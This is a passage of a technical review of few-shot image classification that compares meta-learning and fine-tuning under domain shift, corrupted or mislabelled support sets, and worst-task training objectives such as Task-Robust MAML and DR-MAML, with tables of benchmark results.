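The classification rule does not explain why prototypical networks did worse. Guo and colleagues replaced the linear classifier in their fine-tuning method with class averages, as in prototypical networks. Five-shot accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, was 60.8% with class averages, 60.6% with the linear classifier and 54.2% for prototypical networks. With more examples, however, the linear classifier was more accurate than class averages, perhaps because a single average describes a large and varied class poorly.

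Full fine-tuning changed the first layer of the backbone most. The first layers detect simple patterns such as edges and colours, and they apparently need adjusting for a new kind of image. On mini-ImageNet, by contrast, MAML could leave its backbone almost unchanged.

### Meta-learners designed for shift

The meta-learning methods in these comparisons were not designed for unfamiliar images. Feature-wise transformation, an early attempt to prepare them for such images, rescales and shifts a network's features during training to imitate other kinds of image. When Guo and colleagues added it to three methods, the average accuracy of each fell by 2 to 4 points.

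Tian and Gao (2021), in *Improving the Generalization of Meta-learning on Unseen Domains via Adversarial Shift*, simulated a deliberately difficult domain shift during training. They added a layer that turns an image's features z₀ into z = γ ⊙ z₀ + β, where γ scales each feature channel and β shifts it.

1. Adjust γ and β to increase the model's loss on one training task, with a penalty for moving the features far from their original values.
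2. Apply the adjusted layer to another task to create a harder, artificial one.
3. Update the model to reduce its combined loss on the artificial task and a third, unaltered task.

The best version on medical images used R2D2, a meta-learning method that fits a ridge regression classifier to each support set. The table compares its results with those of Guo and colleagues.

| Method | Skin, 5 examples | Skin, 20 | X-rays, 5 | X-rays, 20 |
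|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 43.6% | 52.8% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| R2D2 with simulated shift | 47.6% | 58.7% | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 48.1% | 59.3% | 26.0% | 31.3% |

Meta-learning can therefore beat a frozen backbone under a large shift. Tian and Gao did not compare their method with full fine-tuning, which does about as well. They also trained their backbone as an ordinary classifier before using episodes. On skin lesions with five examples, this raised the accuracy of R2D2 from 40.6% to 42.8%, and the simulated shift raised it to 47.6%.

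Later methods combined special training with fine-tuning. *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares how methods trained on mini-ImageNet perform on BSCD-FSL and on four sets of photographs, which show birds, cars, plants and places. AFA and ATA are meta-learning methods that train on deliberately altered features or tasks, and the version of ATA in the table also fine-tunes on the support set. IDP, the method the paper proposes, reconstructs the features of the support images from mini-ImageNet features and uses the result as a halfway point for fine-tuning. All scores are for five examples per class.

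| Method | Leaves | Satellite | Skin | X-rays | Birds | Cars | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.3% | 79.1% | 48.1% | 26.0% | 64.1% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| AFA | 88.1% | 85.6% | 46.0% | 25.0% | 68.3% | 49.3% | 61.6% |
| ATA with fine-tuning | 95.4% | 89.6% | 49.8% | 25.1% | 69.8% | 54.3% | 64.8% |
| IDP | 96.9% | 91.1% | 53.4% | 26.9% | 72.9% | 62.8% | 68.9% |

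AFA is about level with full fine-tuning on average, but each does better on different datasets. ATA with fine-tuning beats plain fine-tuning on six of the eight datasets. IDP ranks first in the table. It starts with ordinary classification training, fine-tunes on the support set and finishes with a classifier trained on episodes, so its success doesn't support either side of the argument over meta-learning. The scores come from different papers, so some of the differences may be due to implementation.

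On X-rays, all the methods that Zhang and colleagues list score between 24.5% and 27.5% with five examples, only slightly better than the 20% expected from guessing. The differences between the methods are too small to show much about which is best.

Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned FRN, which classifies a query by how well each class's support features can reconstruct it, five-shot accuracy fell on seven of the eight datasets.

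### Training methods and adaptation methods

A few-shot method combines a way of training the backbone with a way of adapting to the support set. To study the two separately, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, tested every combination of 25 trained models and eight adaptation methods on nine datasets from Meta-Dataset, which include drawings and traffic signs as well as photographs. Within the margin of error, the models ranked in the same order whichever adaptation method was used, and the adaptation methods ranked in the same order for every model.

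The table shows the same kind of experiment on mini-ImageNet, so we can check which results carry over. It compares eight ways of training a ResNet-12, each adapted both with class averages, as in prototypical networks, and by full fine-tuning. Meta-Baseline adds episodes after ordinary training, while COS and IER refine ordinary training. All tasks are 5-way with five examples per class.

| Training method | Mini-ImageNet, class averages | Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuning | Nine datasets, class averages | Nine datasets, fine-tuning |
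|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching networks | 69.8% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 67.9% |
| MAML | 70.1% | 76.2% | 59.7% | 73.1% |
| Prototypical networks | 75.0% | 79.6% | 63.7% | 74.2% |
| MetaOptNet | 77.7% | 81.4% | 65.8% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary classification | 80.0% | 80.8% | 67.0% | 74.9% |
| Meta-Baseline | 79.9% | 81.4% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| COS | 81.0% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 75.7% |
| IER | 82.8% | 84.0% | 69.3% | 77.5% |

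The ranking of training methods carries over very well. With class averages, 27 of the 28 pairs of methods are in the same order on mini-ImageNet as on the nine datasets. The exception is ordinary classification and Meta-Baseline, which are nearly tied on both.

Fine-tuning helps more on the nine datasets than on mini-ImageNet. For the ordinarily trained network, it adds 7.9 points on the nine datasets but only 0.9 on mini-ImageNet. With one example per class, it adds 3.3 points elsewhere and 0.5 on mini-ImageNet. Fine-tuning takes minutes to hours per task, while comparing class averages usually takes less than a second, so a researcher who looked only at mini-ImageNet could reasonably decide that fine-tuning isn't worth the extra time.

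Luo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Mini-ImageNet tasks have only 5 or 25 support images, while BSCD-FSL tasks have up to 250, which gives more data for adjusting a backbone. The shift between training and test tasks is also smaller for mini-ImageNet. They measure this shift by how much the importance of the network's features changes, and get 0.056 for mini-ImageNet, 0.101 for crop leaves, 0.153 for satellite images, 0.186 for X-rays and 0.205 for skin lesions. By this measure, skin lesions are further from the training tasks than X-rays, the reverse of the order Guo and colleagues assumed.

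Results also depend on how the model is fine-tuned. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning works much better with separate learning rates for the backbone and the new classifier, and that the backbone usually needs a far lower rate. Earlier studies typically used a single rate for both, which may have made fine-tuning look more prone to overfitting than it is.

They also trained models on growing portions of the full ImageNet collection. On most datasets, adding classes steadily reduced the error, while adding images of the same classes soon stopped helping. But on Omniglot and skin lesions, the error fell and then rose as the training set grew. More training data can therefore make a network better at photographs in general but worse at handwritten characters.

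The realism of the training images can matter more than the number of classes. *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift* (Chu, Tarroni and Li, 2026) compares two training sets for a related task, finding and identifying pills in cluttered images. One set had 196 types of pill, each photographed alone, while the other had only 32 types but showed them in realistic scenes, together in pill boxes. Systems trained on the second set performed better when pills overlapped.

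### Mini-ImageNet as a training set in 2026

Mini-ImageNet remains a common starting point for cross-domain tests. *SRasP* (2026) uses mini-ImageNet's 64 base classes as its only labelled training data, then tests on eight other datasets. But one of the paper's two backbones had already been trained on the full ImageNet collection without labels, and *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026) tests CLIP, a vision-language model, on BSCD-FSL.

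Because such pre-training can include mini-ImageNet's test classes, *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026) reports mini-ImageNet results only as context.

Karania and Maul (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, show how little we can learn from such a score. They asked whether class prototypes should depend on the query. For each query, their method passes the query and support embeddings through a small network, then averages the altered support embeddings of each class to form its prototype. They trained this network on mini-ImageNet and compared the method with plain prototypes. Both used the same frozen backbone, which had been trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

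| Test images | Plain, one example | Query-dependent, one | Plain, five examples | Query-dependent, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | – | – | 98.34% | 98.33% |
| Birds | 93.26% | 93.47% | 97.88% | 97.79% |
| Satellite | 62.09% | 64.16% | 82.76% | 82.04% |
| Skin | 28.40% | 28.18% | 38.92% | 38.38% |

On mini-ImageNet, plain and query-dependent prototypes differ by a hundredth of a point. On satellite images with one example, query-dependent prototypes are 2.07 points better, and they were ahead in all five training runs. They correct 6.2 of every 100 answers but get 4.2 wrong that plain prototypes got right. With five examples, plain prototypes have the higher average on all three unfamiliar datasets, although the differences are within the variation between training runs. On skin lesions, plain prototypes are slightly better even with one example.

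### When a mini-ImageNet ranking holds elsewhere

A mini-ImageNet ranking predicts well which way of training a given backbone will produce better features for other images. Chen and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both found that methods ranked in nearly the same order inside and outside mini-ImageNet when the backbone and training data were fixed. The ranking is a poor guide to how much a model should adapt, and it is uninformative when every method scores above 98%.

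In the best-known exception, Guo and colleagues reported that prototypical networks beat MetaOptNet on BSCD-FSL, reversing their order on mini-ImageNet. The reversal appears on all four datasets with five examples, but with 50, MetaOptNet leads on all four, although by only 0.03 points on X-rays. Tian and Gao tested both methods with the same type of backbone after ordinary pre-training. With five examples, MetaOptNet led by 44.1% to 39.9% on skin lesions and by 26.4% to 25.0% on X-rays. So the reversal may have more to do with how Guo and colleagues trained the models than with the new images.

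MAML is a more convincing exception. Chen and colleagues found that with a ResNet-10 and five examples, it was 6 points behind prototypical networks on mini-ImageNet, and also behind matching and relation networks. On BSCD-FSL, it trails prototypical networks by less than a point and beats the other two by about 5. Luo and colleagues saw a similar change with a four-layer backbone, where MAML trailed prototypical networks by 4.8 points on mini-ImageNet but led by 3.6 on the nine other datasets. They suspect it had an unfair advantage, because their version is transductive and adjusts its features using statistics from the test images.

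## What happens when images or labels in a task are altered?

In both standard and cross-domain tests, the support and query images of each task come from the same source, and the labels are assumed to be correct. The scores therefore don't measure how well a method works under support-query shift or with wrong labels. Researchers have tested this by altering the images or labels of the existing datasets.

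### A blurred support set

Blur removes edges and fine texture. Suppose it also weakens the network's responses, so that every number in an embedding falls by a quarter. If only the support images in the earlier worked episode are blurry, prototype A moves from (2, 1) to (1.5, 0.75), B from (7, 3) to (5.25, 2.25) and C from (3, 7) to (2.25, 5.25). The clean query at (4, 3) belongs to A, but its squared distance to A rises from 8 to 11.3 while its squared distance to B falls from 9 to 2.1. The classifier now assigns it to B, and the episode score drops from five out of six to four.

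Blurring the queries too would undo the harm in this example, which comes from the mismatch between blurred support images and unblurred queries. All the distances would shrink by the same factor, so every query would have the same nearest prototype as before any blurring.

Altering images can also destroy information, and then altering the support and query images in the same way doesn't help. *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* (2020) reports that several methods scored about 23% to 25% on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks when both sets of images had severe noise, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

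### Test sets for support-query shift

Bennequin and colleagues built three datasets to study the mismatch. Each dataset has several image conditions, such as a type of noise.

1. Split the classes into training, validation and test classes, as usual.
2. Split the conditions in the same way, so that the test conditions are also new to the model.
3. For each episode, draw some classes and two conditions. Take the support images from one condition and the query images from the other.

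Bennequin and colleagues' corrupted version of mini-ImageNet keeps the standard split of classes. It takes its alterations from ImageNet-C, a robustness test for ordinary classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) describes ImageNet-C's 15 types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, each at five severities, plus one extra type for each of the four categories. Bennequin and colleagues dropped the five types that were slowest to compute. They also used images of 224 × 224 pixels instead of 84 × 84 to keep the original severity settings.

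The second dataset applies the same kinds of alteration to the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-100. This is a weaker test, since the 2018 paper found that results on such small images do not predict robustness on larger ones. The third dataset, drawn from FEMNIST, uses a natural change, with the support set in one person's handwriting and the queries in another's. Most people wrote few copies of each letter, so these tasks have only one support image and one query per class.

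### Aligning the two sets

Bennequin and colleagues also proposed transported prototypes, a method that uses optimal transport to move the support embeddings towards the queries. Optimal transport finds a way to move one set of points onto another so that the points move as little as possible overall.

1. Compute the distance between every support embedding and every query embedding.
2. Find the plan π with the lowest total cost, where π(i, j) is the weight that support image i sends to query j. In the usual form, all support images send the same total weight and all queries receive the same total weight.
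3. Replace each support embedding with the average of the queries it sends weight to, ŝ_i = Σ_j π(i, j) q_j / Σ_j π(i, j). It keeps its original label.
4. Compute prototypes from the new embeddings and classify the queries as usual.

In the blurred example, the optimal plan pairs every support image with a query of its own class. The prototypes move to (3, 2.5), (6, 5.5) and (2, 5.5), and all six queries are classified correctly, including one that was misclassified with clean images. But the plan works well partly because each class has the same number of queries. If all six queries belonged to class A, the plan would still pair the B and C support images with some of them.

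The table shows accuracy on corrupted mini-ImageNet and on the handwriting tasks. The last three methods use all the queries of an episode together.

| Method | Mini-ImageNet, one example | Mini-ImageNet, five | Handwriting, one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching networks | 35.3% | 44.8% | 84.3% |
| Prototypical networks | 36.4% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Transductive propagation | 24.1% | 27.2% | 86.4% |
| Transductive fine-tuning | 39.0% | 51.3% | 86.1% |
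| Transported prototypes | 40.5% | 59.9% | 93.6% |

When the support and query images shared the same conditions, transported prototypes scored 64.3% on one-shot and 75.2% on five-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, and 99.7% on handwriting. The mismatch lowers the mini-ImageNet scores by 24 points on one-shot tasks and 15 points on five-shot tasks. With the mismatch, prototypical networks score almost 28 points below the 75.2%, and transported prototypes recover 12 of those points. This is only a rough estimate of how much accuracy the alignment recovers, because Bennequin and colleagues did not report results for prototypical networks without the mismatch.

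Optimal transport accounts for only part of the gain. The method also uses transductive batch normalization, which rescales the network's features using their average and spread in the test images. On five-shot tasks, this normalization alone raised the accuracy of prototypical networks from 47.6% to 53.7%, and transport alone raised it to 55.2%. Using the query images doesn't always help. Transductive propagation, which passes labels between similar images, did far worse than prototypical networks, possibly because the embeddings of the altered support and query images hardly overlap.

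The handwriting result benefits from the task format. Each class has one support image and one query, so equal weights push the plan towards a one-to-one pairing. Polis and Ilin's network gained from the same kind of elimination on Omniglot. A system that classifies each character as it arrives can't use this information.

The apparent loss of 39 points on CIFAR-100 is doubtful. Without a mismatch, transported prototypes reached 88.5% with a four-layer network and five examples. The methods Arnold and Sha tested on clean images reached about 51% on FC100, a similar split by category, and the difference seems too large for alignment to explain.

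All these models trained on altered images, so their scores don't show how well a model with standard mini-ImageNet training would perform on such images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) asks researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions. Even though the test alterations are new, training on several kinds of distortion may better prepare a model for others.

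### Mixed and severe alterations

In *Dual Adversarial Alignment for Realistic Support-Query Shift Few-shot Learning*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2023) object to giving all images in a set the same alteration, because a support set may contain pictures from several phones or cameras. Their version of the test gives each image its own alteration.

They also show that noise can make the alignment inaccurate. If the support and query embeddings have d dimensions and contain noise of size σ_s and σ_q, the possible error in the estimated transport cost grows with √(d(σ_s² + σ_q²)). Their method uses optimal transport, as the earlier *PGADA* (2022) does, but first passes the images through a small network trained to repair them. It outperformed the alternatives on altered versions of mini-ImageNet, tieredImageNet and CIFAR-100. But the repair network is trained on alterations chosen in advance,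 so it may be less useful against unanticipated kinds of damage.

The benefit of adapting to the query can also depend on how severe the alteration is. Karania and Maul changed the brightness, contrast and noise of satellite images together. Their query-dependent prototypes were 0.26 points worse than plain prototypes at severity 3, but 0.75 points better at severity 4 and 1.02 at severity 5. When they changed only brightness and contrast, plain prototypes were mostly as good or better. Training on simulated appearance changes did not clearly improve the method.

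### Moving the characters of Omniglot

Omniglot characters usually sit near the centre of the image, so a model can score well even if it depends on their exact position. In *MetaLearnNCA*, Guichard and Nichele (2026) tested for this dependence in an unusual architecture based on neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly update themselves from their immediate neighbours. The model stores what it has learned from the support set in a grid with the same layout as the image, so moving a character might reduce accuracy.

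The model learned from unshifted support images, and the researchers shifted the query images by one to four pixels, or up to a seventh of the 28-pixel width. Ink that moved off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. The table gives 10-way 5-shot accuracy after training on Omniglot.

| Test images | No shift | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 95.2% | 93.5% | 90.9% | 83.3% | 70.1% |
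| MNIST digits | 84.1% | 84.4% | 82.9% | 77.1% | 59.0% |

The scores without a shift come from a separate set of runs. On Omniglot, the margins of error are about 5 points for the smaller shifts and 9 for the largest. The loss at one pixel may therefore be due to chance, but the loss at four pixels is clear. Guichard and Nichele did not test the other methods, such as prototypical networks, on shifted images. Those methods use convolutional networks, which combine information across neighbouring positions and may tolerate movement better. The standard Omniglot test can miss this weakness, but the result does not show how common the weakness is.

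### Wrong labels in the support set

A wrong label can do as much damage as an altered image. Suppose four correct images of a class have embeddings at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and a fifth, mislabelled image lies at 20. Including the fifth image moves the average from 2.5 to 6, outside the range of the correct images, but moves the median only from 2.5 to 3.

Liang and colleagues used this idea to replace ordinary prototypes. In several dimensions, their median is the point with the smallest total distance to the support embeddings. An average minimizes the total squared distance instead, so outliers influence it more. They also tried a weighted average that gives less weight to images far from the others in their class. Both changes made prototypical networks more robust on mini-ImageNet.

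The paper's most successful method, TraNFS, learns how much weight to give each support image. It uses a transformer, a type of network that compares all the items in a set, to find support images that don't fit and reduce their influence on the prototypes. Its training support sets included deliberate labeling errors, because training on correct labels alone would only teach it to average the images. TraNFS matched leading methods on clean support sets and did much better on noisy ones.

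These methods assume that the correct images form the largest consistent group in a class. With one image per class, there are no others to compare it with. Common techniques for finding errors in large datasets don't help much either, because they often look for images that differ from the training data. In a few-shot test all the classes are new, so correctly labeled images differ from the training data too.

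A pre-trained model can rely less on the labels. *SCAN*, a method in *Generalizable Vision-Language Few-Shot Adaptation with Predictive Prompts and Negative Learning* (2025), was tested on ImageNet with 16 examples per class. When half of the labels were wrong, its accuracy fell by only 2.24 points, to 67.68%. CLIP scores 60.33% with no support images, so most of SCAN's accuracy doesn't come from the support labels.

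### Wrong labels and varying tasks during training

Errors in the training set can damage the embedding before the model sees a test task. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with two meta-learning methods when 15% or 30% of the training labels were wrong, in *Is Meta-Learning Out?*. All scores are for 5-way 1-shot tasks.

| Training method | Omniglot, no errors | 15% | 30% | Mini-ImageNet, no errors | 15% | 30% |
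|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 94.5% | 82.4% | 64.7% | 47.0% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| ANIL | 94.4% | 91.7% | 80.6% | 46.8% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| MAML | 94.5% | 91.6% | 80.7% | 46.8% | 41.6% | 37.5% |

The three methods are equally accurate with correct labels, but ordinary training loses about twice as much accuracy as the other two when 30% of labels are wrong. To find out why, Guan and colleagues measured how much each layer's output changed from one round of training to the next. On Omniglot, wrong labels disrupted every layer in ordinary training, but in the meta-learning methods they disrupted mainly the last layer, which the model adjusts for each task anyway.

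This is good evidence that meta-learning has an advantage in these setups. That advantage may not hold against a stronger version of ordinary training, since Tian and colleagues reached 55.3% on mini-ImageNet with correct labels and a four-layer network, over 8 points more than the 47.0% here.

Guan and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because choosing among all the base classes requires more information than choosing among five. Their formula for the share of correct labels is p = e^(H/m)/C, where H is the total information that annotators provide, m the number of images and C the number of classes. Just enough information to label every image correctly among five classes would give only 5/64, or about 8%, correct labels among 64. The argument fits labels from an automatic clustering program better than labels from people, because someone who recognizes a lion can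 name it however many other classes there are. The results in the table don't depend on this argument, since the error rate is the same for all methods.

The same paper tests mixed tasks, which vary in number of classes but not in kind of image. Omniglot tasks had 5 to 20 classes and mini-ImageNet tasks had 5 to 10. One meta-learning model for all these sizes scored 93.3% on Omniglot and 44.1% on mini-ImageNet. Separate models for each size averaged 92.9% and 41.6%, and ordinary training on the mixed tasks gave 73.0% and 35.9%. Variety in the training tasks thus helped slightly on Omniglot and more on mini-ImageNet. But the test tasks varied over the same range, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar task sizes.

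### Deliberately harmful changes

Random noise is a milder test than changes designed to cause errors. In *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) used full knowledge of the model to make small adversarial changes to support images on both benchmarks, leaving the queries unaltered. These changes reduced the accuracy of MAML, prototypical networks and SNAIL, a method that processes the labelled examples as a sequence. Random changes of the same size had little effect on MAML.

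Altering the images of only one class could also make MAML and SNAIL worse at recognizing another class. Prototypical networks largely avoided this. A likely reason is that prototypical networks compute each prototype only from images of its own class, while MAML uses all the support images to adjust one shared set of weights.

### What artificial changes leave out

Altering existing images makes it easier to identify the cause of an error, because the classes and photographs can stay the same while only the blur or position changes. A test on birds or X-rays also changes the difficulty of the task. Researchers can increase the severity of an alteration gradually to find the point at which a method fails.

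Real changes are less controlled than deliberate alterations. A new camera may come with a new viewpoint, background and choice of subject, and an object may change over time. Testing a model on a blurred photograph of a young plant doesn't show whether it will recognize the plant in flower. Even an unaltered support set can mislead a model if its few images are unusual examples of their classes.

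Evidence from another field suggests these omissions can matter. *SURE-VQA* (2024) tested models that answer questions about medical images, and measured how much of their performance remained after a change. On closed-ended questions, up to 96% remained after artificial corruption, but only 61% after a change in the type of question. A switch to X-rays also hurt more than any artificial change, but changing the question type did less harm on open-ended questions. These models and tasks differ greatly from few-shot classifiers, so the figures themselves don't apply to mini-ImageNet.

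Researchers can instead look for natural differences among existing, unedited images. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (2024) selects support images in which a class always appears with some incidental attribute, and query images in which that attribute no longer helps identify the class. For instance, all the dogs in a support set might be on grass, while the dogs in the queries are indoors. A model that relies on the grass will fail. Bennequin and colleagues likewise suggest replacing their artificial conditions with images from different datasets.

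## What does average accuracy hide about hard tasks?

A benchmark's average accuracy combines hard and easy tasks in whatever proportions the sampling procedure produces, so it predicts accuracy poorly in settings where hard tasks are more common.

### When the mix changes

The model from the earlier example is 90% accurate on easy tasks and 50% accurate on hard ones, whereas a second model might score 80% on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones.

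| Share of hard tasks | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 86% | 79% |
| One in three | 77% | 77% |
| Nine in ten | 54% | 71% |

The first model leads by 7 points when few tasks are hard, but trails by 17 when the proportions are reversed. Running more episodes of the original test would only make the estimates of 86% and 79% more precise. To predict that the ranking would change, we need each model's accuracy on each group of tasks and the new proportions.

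Collins and colleagues trained MAML on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, with each task's characters all coming from one alphabet, as in Omniglot's original test. They then tested it on new episodes from the same 25 alphabets. MAML's average accuracy was 99.2% over all possible episodes, but 76.5% when every alphabet counted equally. On the worst alphabet, it was 33.9%.

The averages differ so much because large alphabets supply far more episodes. An alphabet of 50 characters contains about 40 times as many sets of five characters as an alphabet of 25, but almost 900 million times as many sets of 20. Uniform sampling from all possible 20-way episodes therefore draws almost entirely from the largest alphabets. MAML was trained on this mix, so few of its training episodes came from small alphabets, and its results on those alphabets barely affect the 99.2% average.

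### Three training aims

Researchers can change what a model optimizes instead of only reporting more than the average. Let there be n training tasks, numbered i = 1 to n. F_i(θ) is the average loss on task i when a model starts from weights θ and adapts to each support set. The share of training episodes that come from task i is p_i, and these shares add up to one. Standard MAML chooses θ to minimize the average loss:

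min over θ of Σ p_i F_i(θ).

Task-Robust MAML, the method of Collins and colleagues, minimizes the loss on the worst task:

min over θ of max over i of F_i(θ).

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, propose an aim between these two. Their method, DR-MAML, minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction r of tasks, a quantity known as conditional value at risk:

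min over θ and ξ of ξ + (1/r) Σ p_i max(F_i(θ) − ξ, 0).

Here ξ is a cut-off, and only tasks with a loss above it contribute to the sum. The best cut-off separates the worst fraction r from the rest, and the whole expression then equals the average loss over that fraction. Setting r = 1 gives the ordinary average, while a very small r gives the worst-task loss. (The paper uses α for 1 − r, but α is also the usual symbol for MAML's step size.)

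Each aim can prefer a different model. The losses below are invented, for four equally common tasks and r = ½.

| Model | Losses on the four tasks | Average | Worst half | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 1.4 | **0.60** | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.73 | **0.90** | 1.1 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | **1.0** |

Task-Robust MAML keeps an adjustable weight for each task so that it can find the worst task without evaluating all of them at every step. The weights start equal. Each training step changes θ to reduce the weighted loss and shifts weight towards tasks with high losses. DR-MAML uses a simpler method. It adapts to every task in a batch, keeps the fraction r of tasks with the highest losses, and updates θ using only those.

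### Which changes the worst-task aim covers

Suppose the tasks' shares change from p_i to q_i after training. The new average loss, Σ q_i F_i(θ), is at most max F_i(θ), because an average can't exceed its largest value. It reaches that maximum only if all the weight falls on the worst tasks. Minimizing the worst-task loss therefore minimizes the average loss under the least favourable mix of the training tasks.

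Collins and colleagues extend this argument to a new task whose episodes are a mixture of those from the training tasks, with an allowance for error in estimating each loss from a limited number of episodes. The result doesn't cover a new Omniglot alphabet or mini-ImageNet's novel classes, because their episodes contain characters or classes that appear in no training task. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method helps on either benchmark's test classes.

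DR-MAML aims to protect against fewer changes in the task mix, only those in which no task's share grows by more than a factor of 1/r. With r = ½, a task can become up to twice as common. In the example with two models, hard tasks become nine times as common, so r would have to be 1/9 or less to cover this change.

Reviewers of the paper by Collins and colleagues objected that its method, which protects against every mix of tasks, will focus only on the hardest tasks if tasks differ in difficulty. A task that no model can solve, perhaps because its labels are wrong, could then dominate training. Collins and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that average performance may suffer if some tasks are extreme outliers, and that the method is not robust to deliberately harmful tasks.

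An experiment with sine curves shows this trade-off. The model had to reconstruct a curve from five points. Of the 100 training tasks, 95 had small amplitudes and five had large ones, while the 490 test tasks covered the whole range evenly. Compared with MAML, Task-Robust MAML reduced the squared error on the worst test task from 3.89 to 2.82 but raised the average from 1.02 to 1.09. DR-MAML had a similar worst error of 2.91 and the lowest average, 0.89. (Wang and colleagues print 2.28 instead of 2.82 for Task-Robust MAML, apparently by swapping two digits.)

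### Omniglot alphabets as tasks

If every set of five characters were a separate task, 1,200 training characters would give about 20 trillion tasks, too many to track individually. Collins and colleagues therefore treated each alphabet as one task, with 25 alphabets for training and 20 for testing. They used a four-layer network and trained each model three times. Wang and colleagues kept this design and set r = ½. The table gives one-shot accuracy on the test alphabets.

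| Method | 5-way, average | Worst half | Worst alphabet | 20-way, average | Worst half | Worst alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 93.5% | 91.6% | 82.5% | 67.6% | 60.4% | 49.7% |
| Task-Robust MAML | 93.1% | 91.3% | 85.3% | 74.3% | 68.5% | 58.4% |
| DR-MAML | 93.7% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 74.6% | 66.4% | 51.0% |

On 20-way tasks, Task-Robust MAML beat MAML by 8.7 points on the worst alphabet and by 6.7 points on average. Its training objective ignores the average, but it can still improve the average on new alphabets because MAML had concentrated on a few large training alphabets. On 10-way 1-shot tasks, however, Task-Robust MAML's average was 2.3 points lower than MAML's.

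The gain is much larger on the training alphabets, where the guarantee applies. Task-Robust MAML raises 20-way accuracy on the worst of these alphabets from 33.9% to 82.4%.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from optimizing for the worst task. Task-Robust MAML drew all alphabets equally often during training, while MAML drew them in proportion to their number of possible episodes. Equal sampling alone would have made MAML train far more on small alphabets, but the comparison doesn't include a version of MAML with equal sampling.

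DR-MAML's results on 20-way tasks are mixed. It has the highest average accuracy but trails Task-Robust MAML by 2.1 points on the worst half, the quantity it is designed to improve. On the worst alphabet, it beats MAML by only 1.3 points, less than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues call this surprising. The way alphabets are sampled may be responsible. On the training alphabets, DR-MAML's accuracy is 99.6% on average but 57.9% on the worst, and MAML's results are similar. If small alphabets rarely enter a batch, keeping the hardest half of each batch can't add much training on them.

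### Mini-ImageNet classes in groups

Mini-ImageNet has no alphabets, so Collins and colleagues made tasks by grouping its classes at random. They divided the 64 base classes into eight groups of six to ten, and the other 36 classes, including the usual validation classes, into four groups of nine. Every episode was 5-way 1-shot and used classes from only one group.

| Method | Training groups, average | Worst group | Test groups, average | Worst half | Worst group |
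|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 70.1% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| Task-Robust MAML | 63.2% | 60.7% | 48.5% | 46.6% | 45.9% |
| DR-MAML | 70.2% | 63.4% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 47.1% |

DR-MAML is best in every column, in clear contrast to its Omniglot results. But the comparison is uneven because Wang and colleagues took the other two methods' averages and worst-group scores from the earlier paper, which used batches half as large. They must have computed the worst-half scores separately, which would explain an impossible result for MAML, whose average over the worst two groups is lower than its score on the worst one.

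As on Omniglot, the benefit shrinks on new classes. Task-Robust MAML improves on MAML by 12.7 points on the worst training group but by only 1.2 points on the worst test group, and the smaller gain is within the margins of error. For DR-MAML, the corresponding gains are 15.4 and 2.4 points.

These test groups are also a weak measure of hard tasks. They were formed at random, so there is no reason to expect one to be much harder than another, and MAML's accuracy on the worst group is only 1.9 points below its average. The reviewers questioned the unusual design, which has just eight training tasks and four test tasks. Groups based on a real difference, such as dog breeds versus unrelated objects, would test the methods more severely.

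The technique for emphasizing hard tasks seems to matter little here. Wang and colleagues also tried giving every task a weight that grows with its loss, instead of dropping the easier half of each batch. This scored 49.1% on average across the test groups and 46.6% on the worst group, within half a point of DR-MAML. Training on less than the hardest half of each batch lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. They suggest this is because small batches give a poor estimate of the loss cut-off for hard tasks. A mini-ImageNet batch had only four tasks, so using the hardest quarter would mean training on only one.

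### Predicting which tasks are hard

Finding the hardest tasks takes a lot of computation if a model must first adapt to each candidate task. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) proposes predicting each task's difficulty instead. A second, smaller model learns from past training results to estimate the loss on each candidate, and the main model trains on those with the highest estimates.

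Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, point out that these estimates are always one step out of date. The main model has changed by the time it trains on the selected tasks, so different tasks may now be the hardest. Their version predicts the loss after the latest update. They report that it improved difficulty estimates and performance in tests on sine curves, simulated control problems and the training of language models on reasoning problems. For language models, they prefer problems that the model solves about half the time to the hardest ones.

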